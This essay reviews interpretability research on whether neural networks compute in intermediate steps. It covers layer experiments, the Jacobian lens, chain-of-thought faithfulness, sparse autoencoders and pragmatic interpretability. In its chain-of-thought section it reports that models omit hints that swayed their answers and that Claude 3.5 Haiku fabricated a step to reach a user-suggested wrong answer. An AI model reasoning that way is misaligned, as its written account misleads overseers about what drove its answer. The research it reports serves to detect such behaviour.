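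*Hopping Too Late* (2024), by Eden Biran and colleagues, suggests one reason for the failures. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall whom he married. The models usually identified the performer in their early layers and retrieved the spouse in later ones. But a forward pass runs through each layer only once. If a model stores facts about marriages in its middle layers and identifies Lennon only after them, it can't go back to those layers to retrieve his spouse.

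Biran and colleagues tested this by copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the model could run the layers in between a second time. In some models this corrected more than half of their wrong answers. They tried many pairs of layers and counted an answer as corrected if any pair worked, so the figure overstates what a model could gain from one fixed change. Still, it suggests that many failures happen because the model reaches the right intermediate result too late to use it. The school method of addition avoids this problem because the same step can be repeated as many times as necessary.

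### Choosing the rhyme first

A model can also compute an intermediate result well before that result appears in its output. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model finished the second line with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Since it produces one token at a time, it could instead have started the line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

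When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break and activated a feature for "green" taken from another poem, the model became likely to end the line with "green". The same change at any other position had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The second line compares hunger to a rabbit, and the attribution graph for the word "like" included the "rabbit" features. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different lead-in that suited "habit".

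They repeated the experiment on 25 other poems, activating either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method missed some plans or the model doesn't always plan.

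Planning a rhyme is a better example of a stage than the helix for a sum in GPT-J, because the model picks a word in one place and uses it to choose several others. Similarly, the chess network chose its current move using the square of a future one, although in chess an opponent can prevent the future move.

### What the later layers do

These experiments detect individual intermediate results. A broader question is whether the layers as a whole build on one another's results, or whether most of them slightly improve an existing guess.

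In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested this by deleting single layers from several language models, or swapping neighbouring ones, without retraining. The models kept between 72% and 95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token, though they performed poorly without the first layer. The school method of addition would fail if its steps were removed or swapped, since anyone who added the tens before the units would lose the carry.

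Lad and colleagues suggest that a forward pass has four overlapping phases. The first layers join pieces of words together and take in their immediate context. The next layers build up features. Later layers gather candidates for the next token, and the last ones sharpen the choice between them. The paper's subtitle calls these phases "stages of inference", but they describe the kind of work that a group of layers does, not steps that each deliver a definite result.

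If a model composes intermediate results layer by layer, a question with more steps should need more layers. Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They studied models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, among others, and found no sign that the models used more layers for questions with more steps. The layers in the second half contributed much less than those in the first, and skipping a layer in the second half made little difference to what later layers did.

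They also trained linear maps from the activations of a shallow model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers. Tenney and colleagues had seen a similar "stretching effect" in 2019, when they found that BERT's 24-layer version represented each linguistic property at about the same relative depth as its 12-layer version.

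If doubling the layers gives finer adjustments and no further steps, much of a forward pass is closer to refining a guess than to following a procedure. But this finding concerns how models use extra depth, and a model needs only a few layers to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The finding also comes from measuring the total influence of whole layers, where a small but decisive intermediate result could be hard to see.

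### Words the model doesn't say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such results directly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes, which work separately, and a small workspace whose contents they can all use. Anthropic's shorter account of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), illustrates the difference between the workspace's contents and other processing with a person who can describe a plan for a shopping trip but not the adjustments that keep them upright. The researchers asked whether Claude models have a similar set of shared representations.

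Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures what a layer's activations dispose the model to say. They made a small change to the activations at one position and calculated its effect on the final layer, at that position and every later one. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

In this formula, $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The formula gives a fixed linear map for each layer. Combining this map with the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for tokens, gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in activation space. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at that position or a later one.

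This design addresses much of the worry that the mapping, rather than the model, performs the computation. The lens is linear, and the researchers calculate it once, from general text, without fitting it to an algorithm or a task.

In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. The researchers then measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and "ant" and swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The same swap worked for rhymes. When they swapped "fight" for "light" before the model wrote the second line of a couplet, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the new rhyme had also changed the word before it.

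Across 50 two-step questions, swapping in a randomly chosen replacement of the same type made the matching answer the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures don't necessarily mean that a model skipped the step, since the lens has directions only for single tokens and may miss a concept that no single token names.

The direction for "spider" might already contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly and not an intermediate step. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues made the swaps at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which is hard to explain if both swaps were doing the same thing.

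The order of steps was clearest in a sum. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about 8% of the depth later, and 49 only in the last layers. Activation patching confirmed that the values mattered at the same depths where they appeared. The model was composing results in sequence, which Csordás and colleagues did not find in other models with other tests. This doesn't refute their finding, because if each operation takes about 8% of the depth, a model that has its first result at 71% has room for only two or three more.

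A stage should also be available to more than one later step. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and made the same swap of "France" for "China" in each. The model then gave the capital, language and continent of China. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Models also handled countries best as intermediate results in Yang and colleagues' follow-up.

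### What the workspace leaves out

A second set of experiments shows how selective this is. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

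The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every version of the task. A researcher with a probe would have found the same intermediate result each time, but would have been wrong to think that the model always used it.

When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, yet the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines. The model must keep some record of length in both cases, but it seems to use one form for breaking lines and another for answering questions.

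Sonnet 4.5 mostly handles grammar the way it handles line breaks. It chose past-tense words where a passage needed them, but "past" appeared in the lens only when a question asked about time. Another experiment removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this intervention cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but the model could still judge whether a sentence was grammatical almost as well as before. It could also still classify the mood of a text or find an answer in a paragraph.

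The evidence for stages depends more on the task than on the model. A language model has usable intermediate results when it has to combine facts in a way the question determines. For fluent writing and routine grammar, it may work in stages that the lens can't detect, or it may not work in stages at all. Marks and colleagues' circuits for verbs suggest that it handles at least some grammar in stages the lens can't detect.

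The same experiments give reason for caution about probes, because most of what one probe picked up contributed little to the model's reasoning. The researchers found directions for the intermediate results of 90 questions without using the lens, by averaging the activations from several prompts that implied the same concept. Only about 10% to 15% of each direction's variance overlapped with the lens. Swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from reaching the lens directions later in the computation.

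The lens is also of limited use for finding an algorithm, because it produces a list of concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without the relations between them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may organise these concepts in some richer way, and they don't yet know what causes a concept to enter the workspace. They have found intermediate results that later computation uses, but not the operations that produce them. Outsiders can try the lens on open models but can't repeat the experiments on Claude's weights, which belong to the company that did the research.

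### Writing the steps down

We do long division in steps, writing down each result so that we can use it in the next step. A language model can do something similar by producing a *chain of thought*, a written series of steps before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. The model can therefore take more steps than it has layers, as long as it can put the result of each step into words.

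There is some evidence that written steps can replace some of the hidden ones. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions from Sonnet 4.5, it became much worse at answering school maths problems outright, but its performance fell far less when it wrote out its working. They interpret this to mean that the written working held information the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

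If a chain of thought is a series of stages, changing one written step should change what follows, just as a wrong remainder spoils a long division. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning and by cutting it short. The model relied heavily on what it had written on some tasks, but gave nearly the same answers regardless on others. In those cases the text looked like a procedure but had little effect on the answer.

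Even when a model follows its written steps, they may not include everything that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked two early reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor thought it was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

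These figures measure omissions, and a chain of thought can leave out an influence even when the model did carry out the steps it lists. Someone who peeks at the answer to a long division may still do the division properly afterwards. But a model can also invent a step to reach an answer it has been given. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and added that they had got 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. The attribution graph showed that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested 4.

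The model derived 0.8 from the answer, even though 0.8 appears in the written steps as an intermediate result leading to the answer. The order of the written steps is therefore a hypothesis about how the model works, and researchers have to test it with interventions like any other hypothesis.

A model's written output can also omit its intermediate steps entirely. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on two artificial problems that the networks couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately. With the right training, the networks could solve them after producing a row of dots. Each dot gave the network another position at which to compute, but the dots contained no information about the problem, so any intermediate results the network used were in its activations.

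## Can a network be explained without an algorithm?

Some researchers doubt that explaining a network means finding intermediate results inside it. Some would explain it by its training, task or arithmetic, and others suspect that no short explanation exists.

### Understanding the recipe

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that students can understand the code, but nobody who has all the weights feels that they know how the network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that, at least for now, we understand a network best through the recipe that produced it. The recipe consists of the data, the architecture, the learning rule that adjusts the weights, and the *objective*, a measure of success that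 training is meant to improve.

*A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, which Kording and others published in the same year, recommends that neuroscientists pay more attention to the brain's objectives, learning rules and architectures. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) matches each part of the recipe to a question about brains. For example, the objective may explain why neurons in a region respond to what they do.

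Knowing how a network was trained often helps us predict what changing the training will do. Geirhos and colleagues got a network to rely on shape instead of texture by repainting the training photographs, and they didn't need to posit an algorithm inside the network to do this.

Lillicrap and Kording also argue against expecting a simple algorithm. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, yet three rules are enough to avoid losing. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go perfectly, and any short list would leave out a lot that could improve a player's game. Recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of peculiarities. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. No principle implies these facts, so they must be learned from the world.

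Lillicrap and Kording therefore doubt that a compact "mid-level" model of the brain could work for complicated tasks. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each brain cell, however, may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth.

This is a good argument that a complete working model would have to be long. But a short procedure can use a long list of facts, as when someone looks up a number in a phone book. No principle implies the capitals of the American states either, yet Claude gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin in only two steps. We could describe those steps without listing every capital, and the description would still be at an intermediate algorithmic level.

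Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing networks. They say a useful one would let us write a powerful network without training it. The curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues later built by hand meet this standard for one small part of InceptionV1, though nobody has done the same for the whole network.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a method is more convincing if it reveals an unexpected mechanism than if it finds a known one. Nanda and colleagues' discovery that a network adds numbers using trigonometry is a good example of an unexpected mechanism.

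That network also shows that the recipe is incomplete. The network switched from memorising answers to computing them with angles while its data, architecture, objective and learning rule stayed the same. A defender of the recipe can add training time, but the researchers discovered the angles by looking inside the network and couldn't have predicted them from how long it had trained.

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) makes a stronger claim for objectives. It argues that if researchers found an objective that closely matched the changes in a brain circuit's connections, a more complete understanding of the circuit would be hard to imagine. But someone who knew only the adding network's objective wouldn't know which of its two methods it was using.

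### Fitting the data directly

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, attribute the success of both brains and artificial networks to *direct fit*, a term inspired by Gibson's "direct perception". A network with millions of weights can handle a new case by placing it among similar cases from the huge number of examples it was trained on. This *interpolation* may need only local calculations, such as averaging the nearest examples, and doesn't require the network to learn the rule that produced them.

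Their demonstration used a sine wave, a curve that rises and falls regularly. They trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from the curve between −5 and 5. On new points in that range, it did as well as the formula for the curve. When they tested it between −15 and 15, it failed outside its training range.

They then retrained the network on 30,000 points covering the whole wider range, but gave the curve an arbitrary shape outside the middle section. The network fitted this curve too, though a sine formula would have failed. If the examples are dense and varied enough, a network may rarely need to go beyond them.

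Direct fit makes useful predictions about where networks will fail. Hasson and colleagues discuss a face recogniser that learned from 200 million images of 8 million people and could then recognise people who were not in those images. They expect the same network to do worse on East Asian faces if its training images show only Western ones.

The world also has to have some structure for the network to fit. Hasson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network learned to match photographs to randomly shuffled labels. It memorised nearly all of them, but this didn't help it label new photographs. When trained on the correct labels, the same network could also label new photographs. The architecture, learning rule and objective can't explain this difference, because they were the same both times.

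However, the interpolation account describes which cases a network can handle rather than how it handles them. The new pairs given to Nanda and colleagues' network used the same numbers as its training pairs, so on this account the network was interpolating. Yet it got the new pairs right by calculating angles, not by averaging nearby answers.

Hasson and colleagues accept that one could say their network had "learned" the sine function within its range, but they regard any such representation as a by-product of the data and the fitting. The angles in the adding network also came from fitting the data, but the network failed without them, so they were more than a by-product. A quantity can therefore arise from blind fitting and still be a stage in what the network does.

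*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* defends direct fit as a way of learning to see and suggests that, with enough data, the network's representations come to approximate the objects and scenes that produce the images. If later layers use those representations, direct fit explains where intermediate results come from but doesn't eliminate them.

Hasson and colleagues say that models people can interpret often predict poorly, while models that predict well are often hard to interpret. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, deny that neuroscientists face any fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. This seems right, since using a network to make predictions doesn't stop anyone from studying how it works.

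### Predicting errors from the task

Another approach predicts a network's mistakes from the task it learned. In *Embers of Autoregression*, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2024) applied this to language models, which mainly learn autoregression, or predicting the next token from the tokens before it. They reasoned that such a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where its frequency ought not to matter.

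Ku and colleagues summarise the results for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if the answer was 29. The number 30 is presumably more common in ordinary text. GPT-4 also decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words.

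The prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})\propto P(\text{prompt}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer})$$

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the prompt, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. Suppose a list has 29 letters, and the model's processing of it favours 29 over 30 by three to one. If 30 is ten times as common in text, the model should still favour 30, by ten to three.

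Later models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and their developers train them to reach correct answers as well as to predict text. McCoy and colleagues tested an early one, OpenAI's o1, later in 2024. It was much better than GPT-4 overall, but its accuracy on the cipher task still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write less before giving a likely answer. Both models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the pattern persisted after a large change in training, which is impressive for a prediction that required no knowledge of either model's internal workings.

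By the same equation, a model that counted the letters exactly would rule out 30, however common the number was. So the task explains why the mistakes favour common numbers, but not why the model was unsure of the count, which depends on how it counts. Ku and colleagues themselves suggest using a system's departures from the ideal solution to identify behaviour that needs explaining at another level.

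### Is the mechanism already known?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think it is wrong to say that nobody knows how neural networks work. People designed and built these networks, so we know their structure, what they are for and what function their designers want them to approximate. Guest and colleagues argue that calling such systems mysterious helps to sell "artificial intelligence".

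When a pendulum or a database behaves in ways that experts didn't foresee, we don't conclude that the experts fail to understand it. Likewise, a network's surprising answers don't by themselves show that its mechanism is unknown.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "mechanism". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses a definition from the philosophy of science, on which a mechanism produces something through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Engineers choose a network's units and arithmetic, but training determines much of the organisation, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as grown rather than built. Anyone with access to the weights can read this organisation as numbers, but may not be able to tell from them what it does.

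In June 2026 a computer scientist who blogs as kripken replied that we understand networks at Marr's top and bottom levels but not in the middle. If you want to beat a traditional chess program and you know that it looks only three moves ahead, you can prepare a threat that takes four. Knowing that the program plays chess, or having the computer in front of you, doesn't help much.

Guest and colleagues ask, in a passage that kripken quotes, whether understanding a single unit implies understanding many. A unit does roughly the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical formula. The reply is that many units can do things that one cannot. For example, a single unit can't compute XOR, but a very small network can. Similarly, physicists knew how individual particles move before they learned from statistical mechanics how large collections behave.

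The reply also relies on proofs that networks can, in principle, carry out any algorithm. As kripken acknowledges, these proofs don't show what a particular trained network does.

Guest and colleagues do accept that we don't understand the data stored inside a model. kripken argues that this brings back the question of algorithms, because there are many ways to compress the same data. A chess network might score positions only by counting pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. Two positions with the same pieces would get the same score, wherever the pieces stood. A network that compressed the same games differently would make different mistakes. I think this is the best argument in the reply. The table, the voting rules and the school method all store the same 10,000 sums, and we saw that they fail in different ways when damaged.

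*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against the "Re-description Fallacy", the mistake of thinking that merely redescribing a language model as predicting tokens or multiplying matrices can settle a dispute about its causal mechanisms. The warning is right about disputes over stages, since both descriptions fit a model that has stages and one that doesn't. Still, the network's arithmetic is the best guide to any single answer, because we can run the network on a new sum and see exactly what it does. But we have to run it again for every other sum, and the arithmetic doesn't show which sums are likely to go wrong together.

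### When there may be nothing shorter

The physicist Stephen Wolfram offers a reason to expect that we will often have to run the network to find out what it will do. Some processes are *computationally irreducible*: the only general way to find out what they will do is to follow them step by step. They have no shortcut like the formula astronomers use to calculate where a planet will be next year.

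In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram experimented with simple systems made of rows of cells that change colour according to rules. He changed the rules at random and kept the changes that didn't make the results worse. The systems learned to do what he wanted, but in ways that looked nothing like a sensible design. He concluded that training puts together pieces of irreducible computation that happen to give the right result, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones are lying around. If so, a network might work well even if there is no general explanation of how it works.

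Lillicrap and Kording think a network has to store too many facts for a short description, whereas Wolfram thinks the processing itself may have no short description. Only Wolfram's claim would rule out a simple algorithm, because a simple procedure can use a large store of facts, as when someone looks up a number in a phone book.

However, Wolfram says in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", where some feature of its behaviour is simpler than the whole. Brains and science both depend on these pockets. The pockets also make the claim about networks hard to test, because any simple algorithm researchers find can count as a pocket, and if they find none, the network can count as irreducible.

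To test the claim fairly, we would have to choose a network and a task, and decide in advance how short and how accurate a description must be. If such a description predicted the network's answers to new inputs and the effects of changing its activations, the claim would be false for that network on that task. The trigonometric account of modular addition comes close to passing this test. It is short, and its formulas could replace most of one layer.

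Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model writes fluent prose. We would expect this if Wolfram were right, but also if our tools were still poor. Finding such an account could refute Wolfram, but failing to find one could hardly prove him right, because no general method can find the shortest program that produces a given output.

Wolfram suggests the more practical question of whether a group of similar activation patterns that researchers find in a network is a useful concept or matters only at one place in that network. By this standard, Claude's representation of France looks like a useful concept, because replacing it with the one for China changed the answers to several different questions.

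### One wrong sum

A single mistake makes these explanations easier to compare. Suppose a network that adds numbers from 0 to 99 gives 75 as the answer to 47 + 38. We want to know why, whether it will also get 17 + 28 wrong, and how to fix it. The last row of the table assumes that researchers have found a carry inside the network.

| Explanation | Why 75? | Will it get 17 + 28 wrong? | How could we fix it? |
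|---|---|---|---|
| Training | It saw too few sums like this one, or saw wrong answers | Probably, if it saw equally few sums like that one | Train it on more correct examples |
| Task | 75 may be more common than 85 in the training text | Less likely if 45 is common | Reward correct answers during training |
| Arithmetic | These weights give 75 the highest score | Run it and see | Calculate which changes to the weights would favour 85 |
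| No shorter account | No reason shorter than the whole calculation | Run it and see | Try changes and keep those that help |
| Algorithm | The carry is stuck at 0 | Yes, it will answer 35 | Repair the carry |

The algorithmic explanation gives the most specific prediction about the new sum, but it may be wrong. The network might work like the voting machine, with a faulty rule for adding a number from 45 to 49 to a number from 35 to 39. If that rule votes for 70 to 78 instead of 80 to 88, the answer to 47 + 38 is again 75. But this network will get 17 + 28 right and give 72 for 46 + 36. A lookup table with one wrong entry will get both sums right.

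All three networks might have had the same training data and task, so we couldn't use either to work out which kind we had. If these were the only possibilities, we could find out by giving the network two more sums. With a real network there would be many other possibilities, so we would have to look inside it.

On the other hand, we might not need to know what caused the mistake, because extra training on correct sums could fix it anyway. But it would be hard to know what the training had fixed. It might have repaired the network's carry, or the network might have memorised the answer to 47 + 38 and still get 17 + 28 wrong. We could check by testing many more sums, but if we could explain the original fault, we would know which ones to test first.

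Not every explanation of a neural network's behaviour has to posit an intermediate algorithmic level. McCoy and colleagues explained why GPT-4 counts to 30 more reliably than to 29, and Geirhos and colleagues explained why some networks prefer texture to shape. Neither explanation includes intermediate steps, and both led to successful predictions.

A cognitivist could reply that these explanations show why networks of a certain kind tend to make certain mistakes, whereas the claim was about how a particular system produces a particular answer. That distinction is fair, and explaining a particular answer does require knowing something about the inside of the system, but it needn't be a series of steps. The voting machine has no stages, yet its faulty rule explains its wrong answer just as well as a stuck carry explains the school method's, and we can use the rule to predict which 25 sums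 will go wrong.

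## What follows for interpretability research?

Much interpretability research aims to explain a neural network's behaviour as a series of steps, though not every good explanation takes that form. *Unboxing the Black Box* defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as specifying a network's computation completely, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. Researchers are a long way from this, and it isn't clear that every trained network has such a program to find.

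### A program without source code

Programmers usually write software as source code, which people can read. A compiler then turns it into a binary, a long list of low-level instructions for a processor. Trying to work out what the program does from the binary alone is called reverse engineering.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) compares a trained network to a compiled computer program. In this comparison, the weights correspond to the program's instructions, the architecture to the processor, and the activations to the contents of memory. Features correspond to variables, the separate quantities that a program stores and uses.

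The comparison suggests a way to handle the enormous number of possible inputs. Nobody could understand an image network by checking its response to every possible photograph. Ordinary software has the same problem, but engineers can still understand it because the code is far shorter than a list of everything the program might do. A few lines can state the school method of addition for numbers of any length. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour, so researchers would have the same advantage if they could read them. Olah doesn't expect the result to be simple, since operating systems are also huge, but engineers often manage to understand those eventually.

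We can't interpret a weight without knowing what the quantities it connects represent, just as the instruction y = x + 5 means little until we know what x and y stand for. Olah therefore thinks that, except in a few special cases, reverse engineering a network depends on splitting its activations into parts that people can understand separately.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, which Olah acknowledges in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Training turns an objective directly into weights, so a network never had source code. An engineer who takes apart a word processor knows that its variables once meant something to a programmer, but nobody has that assurance about a network.

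But the comparison requires only separable parts, not stages. The voting machine has no stages, yet it could be written as a program, and an engineer who recovered all its rules would understand it completely.

It would be much worse if the activations didn't split into parts at all. Researchers couldn't interpret one weight without considering all the others, so they would lose the main advantage of reading code, which is learning what a program will do with inputs nobody has tried.

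### How much is left over

Researchers often split activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features, chosen from a very long list:

$$h=b+Dz+e$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a fixed starting point, and $D$ contains the direction for each feature. $z$ gives the strength of each feature, and most of its entries are zero. The error, $e$, is the part of $h$ that the features don't capture. The replacement models used to build attribution graphs rely on a similar tool, a *transcoder*, which learns to predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its activations.

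The errors are substantial. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its normalised error was 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the lowest error was about 11.5%.

Two scores measure how much these errors matter in an attribution graph. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more influential nodes counting for more. The *replacement score* is the share of influence from the input to the output that never passes through an error node. It is usually lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 90% of the influence at each step comes through features, only about 59% travels five steps without passing through an error node.

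Recent work still shows this gap. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs on 100 prompts, and the best scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement. Nearly two-fifths of the influence therefore passed through at least one error node. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports higher scores, about 0.95 and 0.8, for GPT-2 and a billion-parameter Llama model. Both models are very small by current standards, and scores on different models and prompts aren't directly comparable.

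Even these figures overstate how much anyone understands. A feature counts towards the scores whether or not a person can tell what it represents. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can leave out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph for its answer, B, showed that the model had picked out the option labelled B, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct.

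Another prompt, written with scrambled letters and capitals, asked for malicious software. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the prompt.

The features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude would complete with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became more specific as the transcoder got larger. The researchers often dealt with this by grouping related features by hand, which is laborious and makes it harder to tell whether different prompts use the same mechanism.

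Even the successes are partial. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues add that their published accounts of those prompts capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Marks and colleagues found verb-agreement circuits of about 100 features and similar parts that explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on the task. But the smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, where 1 would match the full model. Removing some of the error terms also severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable parts depended on parts that people couldn't interpret.

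None of this shows that networks lack an intermediate algorithmic level. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs improved when they used more features, though each increase helped less, so some of the error may come from using too few features. Some may come from activity that doesn't divide into features, and the scores don't distinguish between the two. Even an incomplete graph can reveal an intermediate stage, as it did with Texas.

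### Starting from the top

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue that these difficulties are a reason to stop trying to reverse engineer networks. They think a description of a huge model short enough for a person to grasp would probably leave out too much. Scientists usually study other complex systems through large-scale patterns, just as weather forecasters track areas of low pressure rather than individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study networks the same way, by looking for representations spread across many units before asking about small parts.

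Their preferred method is *representation engineering*, which Andy Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2023. To study honesty, for instance, researchers can give a model pairs of prompts, asking it to be honest in one and to lie in the other, and find the direction in which its activations differ. They can then use that direction to monitor the model, or move the activations along it to make the model more honest.

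Changing a model's behaviour can work very well without any account of the steps involved. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test of methods for making Llama-3.1-8B reply in a chosen language. A direction found by subtracting average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same calculation using the features of a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the features, but they evidently weren't needed for a good result.

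Controlling a model's behaviour doesn't necessarily explain how the model normally produces it. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which changing a model's activations altered its answer through a route the model didn't normally use. One part of the change carried information about the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was usually inactive. Combining them created an artificial link between the concept and the output.

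Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size is also less decisive than it looks, because researchers may not need to understand a whole model to repair one fault. Weather forecasting doesn't fit their case perfectly either, because forecasters ignore molecules but still use a mechanism at a better level. Their computers calculate, step by step, how air pressure and temperature in one place affect the wind in another.

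*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes a related reply to the charge that mechanistic research is "reductionist". Biologists explain some things by organs, some by cells and others by molecules, and none of these levels is the only mechanistic one. Researchers may likewise need to divide a network differently for different purposes. For example, if a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several, neither description has to be false. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) similarly holds that practical interests determine how far down a mechanistic explanation should go.

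This is a sensible view of how finely to divide a network, and it makes the many competing explanations of the tiny XOR network less alarming. But it doesn't help if no division separates the network into parts people can understand.

### Judging methods by their use

In late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse engineer networks. Their post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends starting with a real problem, choosing a task on which progress can be measured, and trying simple methods before complicated ones. A method that doesn't help with the task shouldn't count as useful, even if it reveals beautiful structure.

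Their own results had led them in this direction. Earlier that year, Lewis Smith and colleagues on the same team had tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including requests disguised in ways that weren't in the training examples. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes that used a few features from a sparse autoencoder did well on familiar requests but noticeably worse on the new ones.

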